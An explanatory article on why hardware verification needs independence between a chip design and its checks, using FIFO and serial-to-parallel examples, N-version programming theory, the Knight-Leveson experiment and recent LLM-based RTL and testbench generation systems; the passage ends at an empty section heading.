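# Loss of verification independence when AI writes both hardware designs and their checks

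## How chips are verified and why designers do not check their own work

If an engineer misreads a chip's specification and bases both the circuit and its tests on that misreading, every test will pass.

Hardware verification is the work of finding such errors before a factory makes the chip. Kerstin Eder's University of Bristol lecture, *Introduction to Design Verification*, defines it as the process of gaining confidence that a design meets its requirements and specification. The specification is the document that sets out what the hardware must do, usually in prose, tables and diagrams. Errors that survive are expensive because nobody can patch finished silicon like software. A division error in the Pentium processor reportedly cost Intel around $475 million, according to *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification* (Liu, Lu and colleagues). For a chip made in a 5-nanometre process, *The Best Verification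 Strategy You've Never Heard Of* (Aerne, Attarha and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of fixing a bug after manufacture at about 41,000 times the cost during coding. Verification accounts for 60 to 70 percent of a chip's development cost and schedule, according to estimates cited in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026).

### From a specification to a circuit and its checks

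A small block shows how the pieces fit together. A FIFO ("first in, first out") buffer sits between a sender and a receiver that work at different speeds and holds data until the receiver is ready. Suppose its specification runs to four sentences:

- The buffer holds up to eight bytes and returns them in order of arrival.
- The signal `full` is high while the buffer holds eight bytes, and `empty` is high while it holds none.
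- A read from an empty buffer has no effect.
- A write to a full buffer has no effect, unless a read occurs in the same clock cycle, in which case both take effect.

The designer turns these sentences into RTL (register-transfer-level code), which is written in a language such as SystemVerilog and describes the value each storage element takes at every tick of the clock. Software translates the RTL into logic gates. For the buffer, the designer writes eight byte-wide registers, a pointer to the next free slot, a pointer to the oldest byte, and a counter. Suppose the designer overlooks the exception in the fourth sentence, so the RTL drops every write that arrives while `full` is high. When a read and a write reach a full buffer together, the oldest byte leaves, the new byte is lost, and the count falls to seven.

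To find this error, a verification engineer builds a testbench, a program that sends inputs to a simulated copy of the design and checks its outputs. The table lists the usual parts of a testbench, along with assertions and coverage, which are used with it.

| Part | What it does for the buffer | What its author has to take from the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Sends read and write requests, many of them random | Which situations are legal and worth provoking |
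| Monitor | Watches the signals and records each byte that enters or leaves | When a transfer counts as complete |
| Reference model | Predicts the correct outputs with a separate program, here a simple software queue | The entire behavior, including the exception |
| Scoreboard | Compares the bytes that come out with the predicted ones | Which outputs must match, and at what moment |
| Assertion | States a rule about signals over time that must always hold | One rule at a time |
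| Coverage | Counts how many of the planned situations the tests exercised | The list of situations that matter |

A check, in what follows, means any artifact that judges the design: a testbench, a reference model or an assertion.

A correct reference model exposes the buffer's bug quickly. After the simultaneous read and write, the model predicts eight more bytes but the circuit delivers seven, so the scoreboard reports a mismatch. An assertion exposes the bug sooner. In SystemVerilog, the exception is `full && read && write |=> full`, where `|=>` means "then, one clock cycle later". The faulty circuit violates this assertion in the next cycle, when `full` goes low.

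If the person who wrote the checks overlooked the same exception, the software queue also drops the new byte, so prediction and output agree. The assertion now ends in `!full`, meaning "not full", and the faulty circuit satisfies it. This is a shared misreading, the same wrong interpretation in both the design and its checks, and it results in a false pass, in which a wrong design passes all its checks. Coverage does not reveal the error either, because it records that a read and a write reached a full buffer together and marks that situation as tested. Engineers therefore sometimes measure their checks directly by inserting a bug into a copy of the design, called a mutant, and seeing whether any check fails.

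### What simulation and proof establish

Simulation runs the design on particular inputs and shows whether it agreed with the checks on those runs. Abraham (2015), in *Design Verification*, a University of Texas lecture, describes a design as a graph of states through which each simulation traces one path. A bug may depend on one transition out of one state, and no simulation is guaranteed to take it. Even the buffer's eight bytes can hold 2⁶⁴ different contents, and a simulator that tried a billion of them every second would need more than 580 years to try them all. Engineers therefore let a program choose inputs at random within legal limits. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has considered this approach for airborne electronics, partly because it removes human bias from the choice of tests. Choosing inputs at random does not remove human bias from the expected outputs.

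Formal property checking either proves that an assertion holds in every reachable state of the design or produces a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that breaks it. Equivalence checking proves that two descriptions of a circuit give the same outputs for every input, and engineers use it mostly to confirm that the gates still match the RTL. Either proof is only as good as what the design is compared with. DeHon (2018), in lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, points out that reasoning about all behaviors still requires a specification, and the Bristol course's *Functional Formal Verification* identifies writing properties as an interpretation step. A tool given the buffer assertion that came from a misreading will produce a valid proof of it, and equivalence checking will pass gates that drop the same byte as the RTL. Large projects such as OpenTitan, an open-source security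 chip, combine the two methods.

### Where the expected answer comes from

Every check compares what the design does with what it should do, so the expected behavior has to come from a source independent of the design. If an engineer ran the buffer and stored its outputs as the expected results, the tests would pass whether or not those outputs were correct. They would catch later changes in behavior, but not errors already present when the outputs were recorded. Eder's *Verification Cycle, Verification Methodology & Verification Plan* puts verification based on the design itself first in a list of common breakdowns.

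The dependence can be partial and easy to miss. In *Verification Mind Games*, Montesano and Litterick consider the same kind of buffer and ask whether a testbench may use the design's own `full` and `empty` signals to avoid overfilling it. They conclude that it may, but only if it also checks those signals. Otherwise, if `full` went high at seven bytes instead of eight, the testbench would stop writing at seven and would not reveal that the eighth slot was unreachable. They call this interoperating with a design, as opposed to stressing it.

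Wan, Su and colleagues (2025) set out the general structure in *FIXME*, a benchmark that measures how well AI models perform verification tasks. They write the outcome of verification as

Δ = F(R, τ, a, M)

where R is the RTL, τ the test cases, a the assertions, M the reference model and F the simulation tool. Δ is either "pass" or "fail". The specification, S, is not among the inputs. It enters only earlier, when someone obtains τ, a and M from an understanding of S. The simulator never consults the document, so a "pass" means that the RTL agrees with that understanding. Of the two ways in which the verdict can be wrong, Eder counts the false alarm as the lesser, since engineers look into every failure and soon find that the design was right. A miss is the more serious, because the team may ship a bad design unknowingly.

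### Why a second engineer reads the specification

Designers used to verify their own circuits, but verification became a separate discipline as designs grew. *I Created the Verification Gap* describes this change from inside the industry. Aerne and colleagues reproduce Wilson Research Group survey figures showing that the average chip project had 7.8 designers and 4.8 verification engineers at its peak in 2007, and 10.3 and 11.4 in 2020. The 2024 survey, which Zheng and colleagues cite, found about 12 designers and more than 14 verification engineers. Aerne and colleagues say the teams were separated because testbenches had come to need specialist skills and because a separate team interprets the specification independently, which exposes design errors. They also warn against the fallacy that a team can verify quality into a product.

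Janick Bergeron worked out the second reason in *Writing Testbenches*, a textbook first published in 2000. He used the reconvergence model, a diagram with two paths. One path runs from a starting point through a transformation to a result, and the other, verification, runs from the result back to the starting point. Verification can expose only errors that arise between those two points. Before writing RTL code, a person has to interpret the specification. If that person also writes the checks, the two paths meet at the interpretation instead of the specification. Verification then shows that the code matches what the designer understood. More testing cannot expose a misreading of the specification, because the misreading happened before the point where the paths meet.

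Bergeron considers three ways to limit human error. Automation removes the person from a step, as when software turns RTL into gates. Mistake-proofing leaves the person a few simple choices. Redundancy has a second person repeat or check the work, and it is the most expensive of the three because the project pays for the labor twice. Nobody in 2000 could automate the reading of a prose specification, so redundancy was the remaining option. When a different engineer writes the checks, each engineer works from the specification separately, so the checks also test the designer's interpretation of it.

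In *Does Your Design Meet Its Specs?*, a chapter of the textbook *Hardware Design Verification*, William Lam argues that the verifier must not only be someone other than the designer but also approach the specification differently. A verifier who follows the designer's style would make the same errors, and "not much would be verified". The buffer's designer thinks in pointers and counters, which make off-by-one errors easy. A verifier who models the buffer as a software queue does not use pointers and so cannot make the same pointer errors.

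Having different people design and verify a chip works well against errors that only one of them makes. If the designer misreads a sentence in the specification, skips a clause or never considers a read and a write in the same cycle, the verifier may well not do the same, and the design and its checks then disagree. As Eder notes, the bug can be in the verification environment as easily as in the design, so the engineers go back to the specification or its author, which often reveals an ambiguous sentence. Errors of understanding are common enough to justify the extra work. *Design Verification* (Abraham, 2020) reproduces a breakdown of design bugs in Intel's Pentium 4, in which miscommunication accounted for 11.4 percent and faulty documentation for another 4.4 percent.

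The arrangement does not catch errors that reach both readers. If the buffer's specification gives a depth of eight and the product needs sixteen, two careful engineers will agree on eight. Validation is meant to catch that mistake by testing whether the specified behavior suits the system around it. MIT's *Testing* (2005) recommends prototypes for validation because they interact with the real world. Designer and verifier can also pick up the same error in conversation, as when an architect wrongly tells a meeting that the buffer "just drops writes when it's full", or when a verifier asks the designer what a puzzling sentence means. Some projects have only one reader. *SystemVerilog for Verification*, another textbook, calls separate groups the ideal but concedes that limited budgets may require one person to do both jobs.

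Verification independence means that an error in the design does not make the same error in its checks more likely. Aviation and automotive safety rules call for separate staff to help achieve this. However, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in a 1986 experiment with separately written software that separate staff do not guarantee it.

### What changes when AI writes both sides

Large language models, which generate text and code, are now used for both design and verification. Zheng and colleagues review systems that interpret specifications and write RTL, assertions, testbenches and repairs. Bergeron's contemporaries could not automate the reading of a prose specification, but now one model can do it for both the designer and the verifier. Many such systems divide the work among several components, which can look like a team. How independent the components are depends on whether they are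 separate agents, have separate contexts or run on separate models.

An agent is a program that gives a model a role, instructions and some tools, and calls it repeatedly until a task is done. Two agents may well run on the same model. In AssertLLM, a system for writing assertions that Liu and colleagues describe, different components analyze the specification, map signal names and write the assertions, and all of them are versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Separate roles can still be useful, since instructions to look for corner cases produce different tests from instructions to write compact RTL. But a "designer" agent and a "verifier" agent on the same model are like one engineer with two job titles, so the design does not get an independent check.

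A model's context is the text it receives in a single call, and it is all the model has to go on beyond its training. If the context includes the RTL when the model writes the checks, the model can take its expectations from the code, including any misreading of the specification. This setup is common. In Wan and colleagues' benchmark, sample tasks ask for a reference model or a testbench "according the spec and RTL". Keeping the RTL out of the context prevents this, but the design and the checks can still come to share an error in other ways. Long specifications can exceed what fits into one call, and Zheng and colleagues list summaries among the remedies. If one agent condenses the buffer's specification to "writes are ignored when full" and passes that line to both the designer agent and the verifier agent, both work from the same error, as happened with the architect's remark in the meeting.

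The model is the trained network that replaces the human reader. Two calls to one model with clean, separate contexts can return different answers because the software picks each word partly at random, but both calls share any settled tendency to skip a certain kind of clause. A second model may lack that tendency, though it is more likely to share it if it comes from the same model family, meaning models from one developer or built on one base model. Even rival developers train on much of the same public text, so their models may share it too.

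CorrectBench, another system in the survey by Liu and colleagues, shows how far the roles can merge. It checks a model-written testbench by running it on several model-written RTL designs, which are assumed to be imperfect, and tabulates the results by design and test scenario to find errors in the testbench. This can work when the designs have different errors. But if the model habitually omits the clause about simultaneous reads and writes, the designs and the testbench agree in that scenario, and the table does not reveal the error.

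## How shared errors let a wrong design pass

A design can be right or wrong, and so can the check used to test it. That makes four combinations, but the engineer who runs the tests sees only "pass" or "fail".

| Design | Check | Verdict | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Pass | The verdict is correct |
| Right | Wrong | Fail, if a test makes the check reject a correct output | A false alarm; engineers investigate and repair the check |
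| Wrong | Right | Fail, if a test provokes the bug | The check has caught the bug |
| Wrong | Wrong | Pass, if the check accepts the design's particular wrong output; otherwise fail | A false pass, or an alarm that can expose both errors |

The design can pass in every row, because the tests may never reach the error. *The Logic of Verification*, a set of slides on software testing by Bolton and Bach, describes the temptation to conclude that a product is good when a check reports no problems.

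In the last row, a false pass requires the two errors to match. Suppose the designer makes the buffer drop the new byte when a read and a write reach it together while it is full, but the verifier takes the same sentence to mean that neither request has any effect. Both have misread it. The circuit delivers its oldest byte, the reference model predicts no output, and the scoreboard reports a mismatch. The engineers then check the specification and find that both interpretations are wrong. If the verifier had made the designer's mistake, the outputs would have matched and the engineers would have had no reason to check.

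### How correlation changes the odds

Take one particular error, such as the dropped byte. Let p be the probability that the design contains it. Let q be the probability that the check is blind to it, meaning that the check would accept the resulting output. A false pass requires both. If the two events are independent, its probability is pq. If they are not, it also depends on their correlation r, which is 0 when neither event makes the other more likely and 1 when they always occur together. Statisticians define r as the probability of both events minus pq, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging the definition gives

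P(false pass) = pq + r·√(p(1 − p)·q(1 − q))

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the first term is 0.02 and the square root is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. At r = 0, the probability of a false pass is 2 percent, so the check catches 80 percent of wrong designs. At r = 0.5, the probability rises to 8 percent and the check catches only 20 percent of wrong designs, although the designer and verifier make errors as often as before.

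Correlation also reduces what a project gains from better checks. Halving q to 0.1 cuts false passes from 2 percent to 1 percent at r = 0, but only from 8 percent to 5.5 percent at r = 0.5. A team cannot estimate r by studying the design and the check separately, because r depends on how often both are wrong about the same point.

### Why authors who never talk still fail together

r can be positive even if no one copies or confers. Research on N-version programming explains why. In this technique, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. Estimates of its reliability relied on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out what that assumption implies.

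They imagined the whole population of programmers who might take on the job and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose program would fail on input x. The quantity measures how hard that input is to get right. Now pick two programmers at random and let them work without any contact. On a given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the probability of a joint failure on a randomly chosen input, average θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

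P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than the first term alone predicts, even if their programmers work entirely separately.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins that land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If one of the two conditions is picked with equal probability and both coins are tossed independently under it, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25 because they share the condition.

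The gap is much larger when errors are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.5, and the rest are easy, with θ = 0.001. The mean of θ is 0.00599, so if the programs failed independently, both would fail on about one input in 28,000. The mean of θ² is 0.0025, so both actually fail on about one input in 400, roughly 70 times as often. Once one program has failed, the input is probably a hard one, and the chance that the other has failed too rises from 0.6 percent to 42 percent. In the earlier formula, r is about 0.41, entirely because of the uneven difficulty of the task.

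Adding versions helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one distribution that Eckhardt and Lee considered plausible, a voting system needed seventeen versions to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, compared with five under independence. On any input where θ exceeds one half, extra voters make a wrong majority more likely. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe the dependence, because the chance of a shared error varies from input to input. The r in the false-pass formula is best read as an average that hides a few inputs where a shared error is very likely.

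Two calls to one language model fit this theory almost literally. The population is the set of programs the model might write from a given prompt, and each call draws one at random. If the model omits a certain clause half the time, θ is 0.5 for every input that depends on that clause.

Measurements on AI-written code must also allow for some tests being harder than others. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) count the tests that two programs both fail and compare the count with the number expected by chance, which is F₁F₂/T if one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂. They analyze ordinary and edge-case tests separately so that a few hard cases do not dominate the result.

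### Two methods instead of one

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two authors use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. On a given input both programs now fail with probability θA(x)·θB(x), and averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θA)·(mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

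A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

With the earlier numbers, if 1 percent of inputs are hard for A and a different 1 percent are hard for B, joint failures fall to about a third of the rate predicted by independence. If half of the hard inputs are hard for both, joint failures are still 35 times that rate. A second method therefore has to be reliable on the inputs that are hard for the first, and a moderate overlap removes most of the benefit.

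Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review this research in *Modelling software design diversity* and doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They report that Littlewood and Miller computed a negative value from one experiment with deliberately seeded errors, but they call that case contrived. Diversity can also reduce reliability. If a second method differs greatly from the first but produces much worse programs, the pair may be less reliable than two programs written by the better method. A project that chooses an unusual but weak model to write its checks takes the same risk, because q rises even though r falls.

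### The Knight-Leveson experiment

The theory predicts dependence but not how much. Knight and Leveson measured it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students in senior and graduate classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program, part of a simple anti-missile system, read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had already rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it.

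Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another and answered questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Every program got a different set, because a common set might have removed faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, and a single wrong one counted as a failure.

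The programs were reliable; six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many, and on 704 of these at least three programs failed. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, although less than one shared failure would be expected by chance for that pair.

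Shared schooling does not explain the overlap, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities. Professional experience did not prevent common faults either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several. Some of the faults resemble the buffer's overlooked exception. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for this or any other common fault. They suggested that compilers and tests tend to catch unique slips, while common faults survive because they reflect parts of the problem that are hard for everyone.

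### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had championed N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for several years. They objected that the programmers were students following a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. In their own study of six programs, each written in a different language, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

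In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA study had counted faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which Knight and Leveson thought made the six designs practically the same. Meanwhile, a NASA-led study of twenty programs from four universities had also concluded that failures were not independent, and one of the critics had taken part in it. Knight and Leveson repeated that they had claimed only that independence did not hold for the particular program in their experiment, and that other programs might behave differently.

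Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence, because their critics offered no failure data to counter theirs. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli went further and argued that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. A second version can still be useful. Littlewood and colleagues note that when Knight and Leveson combined their programs into voting groups of three, the groups were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some single programs.

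### Failing together and failing identically

One of the critics' objections applies more strongly to verification than to voting. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a multi-version system gives a wrong result only if its versions make similar errors at the same moment. Knight and Leveson counted every simultaneous failure of a majority, even when the wrong outputs differed, because a system without a usable answer has still failed. That definition is right for flight control, but in a testbench engineers want to see a disagreement, even if both sides are wrong.

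Counts of joint failures, including the 1,255, are therefore an upper limit on the number of inputs where comparing outputs would have missed the error. The true number may be lower, depending partly on how many bits the output has. Two wrong values of a one-bit signal such as `full` are always the same, so a comparison misses every joint failure on that signal. Two wrong 32-bit numbers can differ in billions of ways and will usually match only if the same misreading produced both.

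A false pass also requires the design and its reference model to agree on every test that reaches the error. The Irvine program that failed on all 323 of the Virginia program's bad inputs also failed on 613 others. As a reference model, it would have raised a false alarm on each of those 613, and engineers would have started to investigate. Other faults can therefore expose a shared mistake. The danger is greatest when the design and reference model are otherwise correct, which will become more common as AI models improve.

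Comparing the code of two programs does not reliably show whether they will fail on the same inputs. Four of the 27 programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors caused correlated failures, because special inputs were difficult to handle in several parts of the solution.

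More testing may not remove the shared errors either. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight program versions, which found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They suggest this may be because people who write test data tend to make the same errors as the programmers. The UCLA figures are consistent with the study's finding, though the numbers are tiny. Testing after acceptance uncovered only five more faults, two of which were identical.

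### Two engineers as the baseline

Having a second engineer write the checks never guaranteed independent errors (r = 0). Knight and Leveson's students worked 3,000 miles apart from a carefully revised specification, and their programs still failed together about ten times as often as chance predicts. The fair comparison for AI-written designs and checks is therefore with those written by two people, and the question is how much correlation a shared model adds to what the task already produces. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and counted 429 coincident failures, where independence predicted about 115.

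The direction of the effect and the reason for it carry over to a chip project, but the factor of ten can't be used as an estimate for one. Student programs of a few hundred lines are very different from a processor, and the 27 students all did the same job, whereas a designer and a verifier do different ones.

### Where the theory fits hardware

The theory fits a reference model well, because it is in effect a second version of the design. Knight and Leveson note that several researchers had proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting the output wherever they agreed, so that nobody had to work out the right answers. Two earlier experiments had judged their programs this way, so they could not have detected an error the programs shared.

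For a circuit, an input must be defined as a whole sequence of signals, because the buffer's response to a write depends on what it already holds. Littlewood and colleagues treat the inputs of a reactor protection system in the same way. RTL and a software queue also count as different methods in Littlewood and Miller's sense, and this difference lowers the covariance for pointer errors, as Lam's advice to verifiers implies. It lowers the covariance much less for misreadings of the fourth sentence in the buffer's description, because both authors have to read that sentence before they start using different methods.

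Assertions fit the theory less closely. An assertion forbids some behaviors and permits all others, so it can accept a wrong output without sharing the designer's mistake. The rule that `full` and `empty` are never high together is correct, and the faulty buffer satisfies it. Here q is high because the rule doesn't cover the error, and r may be zero. A missing test has a similar effect, because even a perfect reference model cannot expose a bug that no input triggers. A shared error may still explain the missing test, since a verifier who overlooked the exception has no reason to plan a test for it.

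Mutants help expose these gaps, because a mutant that no test detects reveals either a missing test or a weak checker. *Who's Watching the Watchmen*, a paper on measuring the quality of hardware verification, describes software that generates mutants automatically. The paper acknowledges the common objection that no tool can imitate every mistake a designer might make.

A mutation score also can't reveal shared misreadings of the specification. It estimates q for the bugs that the tool inserts, but the tool doesn't use the specification to choose them, so the score doesn't measure r. A testbench whose software queue drops the new byte could catch every inserted pointer error and score 100 percent, yet it would report a failure if someone corrected the design.

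## One reading of an ambiguous specification

When a designer and a verifier both misread a clear sentence in the specification, anyone who rereads it can find the mistake. The mistake is harder to find when the sentence is ambiguous, because the text supports the wrong reading as well as the right one.

*A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (Kong, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from RTLLM, a benchmark of 50 design tasks, each with a specification and an official testbench. The circuit, a serial-to-parallel converter, receives a byte one bit at a time and outputs all eight bits together, along with a signal that marks the output as valid. The specification allows this signal to go high either in the clock cycle when the eighth bit arrives or one cycle later, but the official testbench accepts only the later cycle.

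### The converter, its test and its assertion

A simplified version shows how completely a design and its checks can agree on the wrong cycle. Suppose the specification reads: "Bits arrive on `din`, most significant bit first, while `din_valid` is high. When eight bits have arrived, `dout` holds the byte and `dout_valid` is high for one cycle." A model that takes "when" to mean the same cycle might write this RTL:

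```systemverilog
logic [6:0] bits;    // the bits stored so far
logic [2:0] n;       // how many there are

always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (rst) n <= 0;
  else if (din_valid) begin
    bits <= {bits[5:0], din};
    n    <= n + 1;   // wraps from 7 to 0
  end

assign dout_valid = din_valid && n == 7;
assign dout       = {bits, din};
```

While the eighth bit is arriving, `n` is 7 and `bits` holds the first seven bits. The last line joins them to the eighth bit, which it reads directly from the input.

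With the same reading, the model might write this test, which sends one byte after a reset and then leaves the input idle for a cycle:

```systemverilog
for (int i = 1; i <= 9; i++) begin
  @(negedge clk);
  din_valid = (i <= 8);
  din       = (i <= 8) ? data[8 - i] : 0;
  #1;
  if (dout_valid !== (i == 8)) $error("valid wrong in cycle %0d", i);
  if (i == 8 && dout !== data) $error("wrong byte");
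end
```

The assertion is `eighth |-> dout_valid`. The checker keeps its own count of the bits and holds `eighth` high while the eighth one is arriving, and `|->` means "then, in the same cycle". For the byte 10110010, the simulation runs as follows:

| Cycle | `din` | `n` | `dout_valid` | Same-cycle test requires | Assertion | Next-cycle test requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Does not apply | 0 |
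| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Does not apply | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Does not apply | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Does not apply | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Does not apply | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Does not apply | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | Does not apply | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 | Holds | **0** |
| 9 | idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | Does not apply | **1** |

The design, the test and the assertion agree in every cycle. They would agree for any other byte too, and a formal tool would prove the assertion.

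The last column shows the results of a test written for the other reading, with `i == 9` in place of `i == 8`. It reports three errors: the valid signal is high in cycle 8, it is low in cycle 9, and the byte in cycle 9 is wrong. By then the stored bits have shifted one place, so `dout` shows 01100100, and a neighboring circuit built to read the byte in cycle 9 would receive that value. The design also violates the assertion for cycle 9, `eighth |=> dout_valid`, which differs from the assertion for cycle 8 by a single character.

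### What VeriRefine checks and what it misses

Kong and colleagues came across this ambiguity while testing VeriRefine, a system that makes a model write down its interpretation of a specification before it writes any RTL. For each signal that the circuit drives, the model records whether the hardware behind it is clocked, which clock and reset it uses, and an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and the value to assign. Every rule must quote, word for word, the sentence in the specification that justifies it. Software rejects records with missing or invented fields. An audit then checks that each rule has its quotation, that the records are consistent and cover the described behavior, that state machines are complete, and that the design follows basic rules of circuit construction. The model then writes the RTL from the audited records alone.

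Writing the interpretation down helps a good deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 32 of the 50 RTLLM tasks from the specification alone, and 41 with the audited records, before any repair. One of the tasks was a pulse detector, whose output must go high in the last cycle of each pulse. The specification includes an example trace, yet Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo both wrote circuits that raised the output too late. When the models had to classify the output as clocked or unclocked and cite a sentence to support the choice, both got it right on the first attempt.

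VeriRefine also generates its own tests from the specification alone, without access to the generated RTL, the benchmark's reference design, the official testbench or any outside verification plan, so the RTL cannot bias the tests. A model first turns the specification into a plan that lists behaviors to verify, coverage goals and concrete scenarios, including corner cases and a pseudo-random run of 80 or 200 cycles. It then turns the plan into a program that drives the inputs.

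That program contains no expected outputs. On VerilogEval, a benchmark of 156 short exercises, a script feeds the same inputs to the generated design and the benchmark's reference design and compares the results. The tests are therefore chosen independently of the RTL, but judging the results requires a correct design that someone else has already written, which a new chip project doesn't have. Two rounds of repair, using simulation failures as feedback, fixed another six RTLLM designs and ten VerilogEval designs.

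Six designs still failed the official testbenches. Kong and colleagues attribute three of these failures to defects in the benchmarks:

- The official test for a divider, `radix2_div`, requires a handshake signal that the specification never mentions.
- The test for a frequency divider uses a different module name from the specification and assumes division by six, which the specification leaves open.
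- The test for the VerilogEval task Prob099 connects outputs that the reference design does not have, so the simulation stops before it checks anything.

VeriRefine's own tests passed the first and third of these designs, which Kong and colleagues take as evidence that the specification and the official testbench disagree. This is weak evidence for the divider, since they describe a comparison with a reference design only for VerilogEval, but the unmentioned handshake shows the mismatch without it. In *VERI-SURE*, Liu, Zhou and Jiang (2026) found the same mismatch in Prob099.

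Two other failures came from what Kong and colleagues call stable misreadings. The pattern of wrong outputs barely changed however often the model regenerated the design. The researchers ran the model at its least random setting, which favors repetition, but each retry included new feedback about the error.

The serial-to-parallel converter was the sixth failure. The audit checks whether the records are faithful to the specification, and both readings are. Rules for cycle 8 and cycle 9 can even be based on the same quoted sentence. The ambiguity was discovered only because the person who wrote the official testbench had chosen cycle 9, while VeriRefine's model had chosen cycle 8. If the model had also supplied the expected outputs, it might have chosen cycle 8 again, and the design would have passed.

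### What the specification or the plan leaves out

A specification can be clear and correct in every sentence and still leave part of the design undefined. *VeriLadder* (2026) gives the example of a request for a push-button debouncer, a circuit that filters out the flicker of a switch as its contacts close. The request is neither false nor ambiguous, but its reader must guess how many cycles the input has to stay stable, whether the output is active high or low, and what the output shows after a reset and during the flicker.

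Gaps of this kind are common enough to affect benchmark scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines 306 faulty designs that five models wrote for VerilogEval. It attributes only 41 to poor knowledge of the hardware language and most of the rest to misinterpreted descriptions. Ambiguous descriptions accounted for a smaller share than gaps in circuit knowledge, but the problem was similar for weak and strong models, as one would expect if the descriptions lack the needed information. One description first specifies a circuit that detects any change in a signal and later one that detects only changes from 0 to 1. Another does not state whether an enable signal acts while it is high or only when it rises. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) lists similar gaps, including the initial values of registers and the conditions that trigger clocked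 logic.

Kong and colleagues cite another sign of how much such details matter. GPT-4 solved 60 percent of VerilogEval's tasks from descriptions that a model had generated from the reference RTL, but only 43.5 percent from human-written descriptions of the same circuits.

A model does not always fill a gap in a specification the same way. According to *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026), repeating the same underspecified prompt produces designs that all compile and seem to match it but give conflicting outputs for the same inputs. These conflicts are useful because they show where the prompt is incomplete. They won't appear if the model makes the same choice every time, such as making every output active high.

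Many systems first condense the specification into a plan, and requirements can also be lost at this step. Suppose the converter's specification adds that the sender may pause in the middle of a byte, but the planning agent leaves this out. The designer agent may then write a counter that restarts whenever `din_valid` goes low, which discards the bits received before a pause. The verifier agent, working from the same plan, writes tests that always send eight bits in a row. The tests all pass because none contains a pause.

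Coverage does not expose the omission either, because pauses are not on the list of planned behaviors. Code coverage records which lines of RTL the tests executed, so it cannot detect missing logic.

Zhang and colleagues found that models tend to follow the main instructions in a long description and overlook finer points. In one task, the circuit had to compare each bit with its left neighbor, but the model's circuit compared it with the right one.

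### Why some systems share a source on purpose

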